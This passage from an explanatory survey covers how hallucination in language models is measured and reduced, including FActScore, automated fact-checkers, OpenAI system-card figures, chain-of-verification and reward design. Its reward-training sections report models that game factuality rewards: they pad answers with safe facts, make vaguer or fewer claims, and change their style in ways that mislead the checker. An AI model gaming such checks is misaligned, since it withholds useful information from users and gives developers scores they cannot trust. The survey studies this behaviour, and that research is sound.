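*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a stronger link between neighbouring errors. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult passages may explain some of this link, but the ratio stayed above one when the analysis used only answers with both supported and unsupported claims.

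The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these by the paper's ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which is about 80% and 50%. The larger model therefore did better in both situations, and its ratio is higher mainly because it makes fewer errors to begin with.

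### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A single grade of right or wrong says little about a long answer that mixes true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a finer measure that most later work has adopted:

1. Split the answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each.
2. Look up each one in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
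3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won three Nobel Prizes" contains three facts: her birthplace, her profession and the number of prizes. She won two, so the last is wrong and the sentence scores 67%. A model's score is the average over the prompts it doesn't decline to answer. The method counts every fact as equally important and assumes that the source is consistent.

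Min and colleagues used FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that a reliable source supports, to evaluate model-written biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which searched the web, scored 71%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Those systems are long out of date, but the measure is still in use.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so researchers now automate it. FActScore's automatic version compares claims with Wikipedia, while a later tool, SAFE, runs several Google searches per claim. Zhao and colleagues built BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims it can't confirm there. They compared the three tools with people who had full internet access.

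| Tool | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore did worst partly because it rejects true claims that are missing from a person's Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues had reported that its overall score was within two points of the score from human checkers, but those checkers also relied on Wikipedia.

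A model can raise the percentage of its claims that are supported just by making fewer or vaguer claims. An answer with nine of ten claims right scores 90%, while one with 43 of 50 right scores 86%, even though the second gives the reader far more correct information. Similarly, "born in the 1940s" is easier to get right than an exact date. *Core* (2024) showed that popular measures of this kind often give high scores to obvious or repetitive statements, and proposed counting only informative, non-repeated claims. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score ignores what an answer leaves out. A fair comparison therefore needs at least the number of supported claims as well as the percentage.

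### Why some reasoning models hallucinated more

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reported that both reasoning models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's set of questions about people.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its small size, which leaves it with less knowledge of the world. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right and wrong ones, but said the cause needed more research. The figures fit this observation. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%. Right answers account for 12 of the additional 29 percentage points, and wrong answers for 17. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently published no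 further details of the test, and doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

Making more claims doesn't always explain why a model has a lower share of supported claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two open reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The share of supported claims was 38% for QwQ-32B and 51% for its counterpart, but QwQ gave more correct facts. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower share than DeepSeek-V3, 45% against 55%, and also gave fewer correct facts. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and programming had neglected factual accuracy.

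OpenAI made factual accuracy a training goal for its next generation of models, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which o3 lists the claims in a model's answer and checks them on the web in groups of ten. In biographies written without web access, 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 3.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason. With web access, o3's rate was 5.7% and GPT-5's was 1.0%.

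OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT users, the share of wrong claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The share of answers with at least one major error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The number of correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the improvement didn't come mainly from saying less. The automatic grader agreed with people on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI found that it tended to catch real errors that the people had missed.

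Later progress was uneven. According to the online magazine Aigazine, OpenAI reported that with reasoning, 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures must come from a different test or grader than OpenAI's original chart, where GPT-5's rate is much higher. Longer reasoning has no consistent effect in more recent models either. It helped GPT-5.2 on legal questions but made Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinate more.

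### When a familiar association wins

Reasoning can also fail when a strong association outweighs the information in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because they associate short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

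The researchers tested whether such errors come from missing knowledge. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. A description might say that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein and leaves Fermi. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. Error rates on the descriptions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, and many errors remained even when the model answered the separate questions correctly. On 500 everyday problems like the car wash, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so errors should be rarer in ordinary use.

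Hu and colleagues also prove that a model gives the wrong answer when that answer's association is sufficiently more common in the training text than the right answer's. But the proof assumes that, once the question has named the two candidates, the rest of its wording doesn't change how plausible each one is to the model. This comes close to assuming the failure that the proof is meant to explain, so the experiments are better evidence.

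### Checking a draft

If a model can recognise a false claim when it meets the claim alone, a developer can have it check its own draft. A method called chain-of-verification does this in four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes a question for each claim that needs checking.
3. It answers each question in a new session that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It revises the draft wherever the answers disagree with it.

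In Zhang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 said that 10,733 was not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. When asked in a separate session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly said no. The separate session matters because the model would otherwise be continuing text that includes its first answer. Checking a long answer this way takes considerable extra computation, since a biography with 35 claims may need 35 additional short answers and a revision. It also can't correct a fact the model has learned wrongly, because the model will probably give the same wrong answer both times.

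A developer can check a draft without verification questions by having the model write several complete answers to the same prompt, counting how many support each claim in the draft, and removing or marking claims with little support. Errors that follow other errors may be harder to catch this way. Chakrabarti scored unsupported claims with semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for claims that came right after another unsupported claim than for the first one in a series, and there were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims.

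Tan and colleagues found that a second model can catch errors that the first model repeats consistently. The second model will miss an error if it has learned the same falsehood, but giving it access to documents reduces this risk.

Checkers also raise false alarms, as probes do. BAFE's agreement with people would suggest that a checker misjudges 11% of claims. At that rate, it would flag about five true claims in an answer with 50 claims and only one error. Deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones, so it makes sense to check the flagged claims again more carefully.

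The timing of checks also matters when several models work in sequence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a four-stage process that turned raw facts into edited conclusions. GPT-4o's ability to detect hallucinations fell by 21 percentage points over the four stages, because a specific false fact is easier to check than a conclusion that rests on it. Checks between the stages cut the share of hallucinations that survived by 42 points, and worked better than the same checks at the end.

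Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer a weaker one as it wrote. When the two models' predictions differed enough, the software reduced the probability of tokens on which the difference was unusually large or small. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. But the stronger model has to run throughout, and a developer who can run it that much could often have it write the answer instead.

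### Rewarding supported claims

Checking every draft adds to the cost of every answer. Training a model on the results of such checks moves most of the cost to the developer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta did this with the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μR,

where T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number that a web search supports. R is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the developer sets the weights λ and μ. Because of the "+ 1", a single true claim earns only 0.5 for precision, while 45 true claims out of 50 earn 0.88, so extremely short answers don't pay.

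The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's averages over the six sets of questions. The last column is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| What the reward includes | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
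| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the highest precision gave the least useful answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, a model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance prevented most of this padding and still halved the number of unsupported claims. The researchers had to cut the checker's time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, and they ran it on 32 high-end processors in addition to the 40 used for training. No human checked the results, and the final scores came from the same kind of automatic checker that produced the reward.

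Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward lowered the share of wrong claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B by 39%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. General answer quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when the reward was the share of supported claims. The researchers think that partial credit rewards changes in style that mislead the checker.

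An all-or-nothing reward should favour short answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with ten claims gets the reward 82% of the time, and one with 50 claims gets it 36% of the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found this problem with a stricter version, which gave no reward if any sentence was contradicted or merely unsupported. To fix it, they had other models list the points a good answer to each question should cover, and rewarded the model they were training for covering them.

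| Model and reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage of listed points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, support, coverage and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, no training | 21% | 36% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, support only | 51% | 16% | 8.6 |
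| DeepSeek-R1-8B, coverage only | 15% | 53% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, support, coverage and relevance | 38% | 46% | 17.8 |

Rewarding only support made both models leave out much of what users needed and made them worse at creative writing. The combined reward improved both support and coverage, though it improved each by less than rewarding that one alone. These results may differ from Chen, Asai and colleagues' because the two checkers treat claims that the documents neither confirm nor contradict differently. The stricter checker encourages models to drop such claims, while the more lenient one allows them, including any that are false.

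In Wang and colleagues' study, none of the rewards helped with biographies that the models wrote from memory. The share of biographies with every sentence supported stayed near zero because the models had too little information about the people. Wang and colleagues suggest giving such models more knowledge or letting them look facts up.
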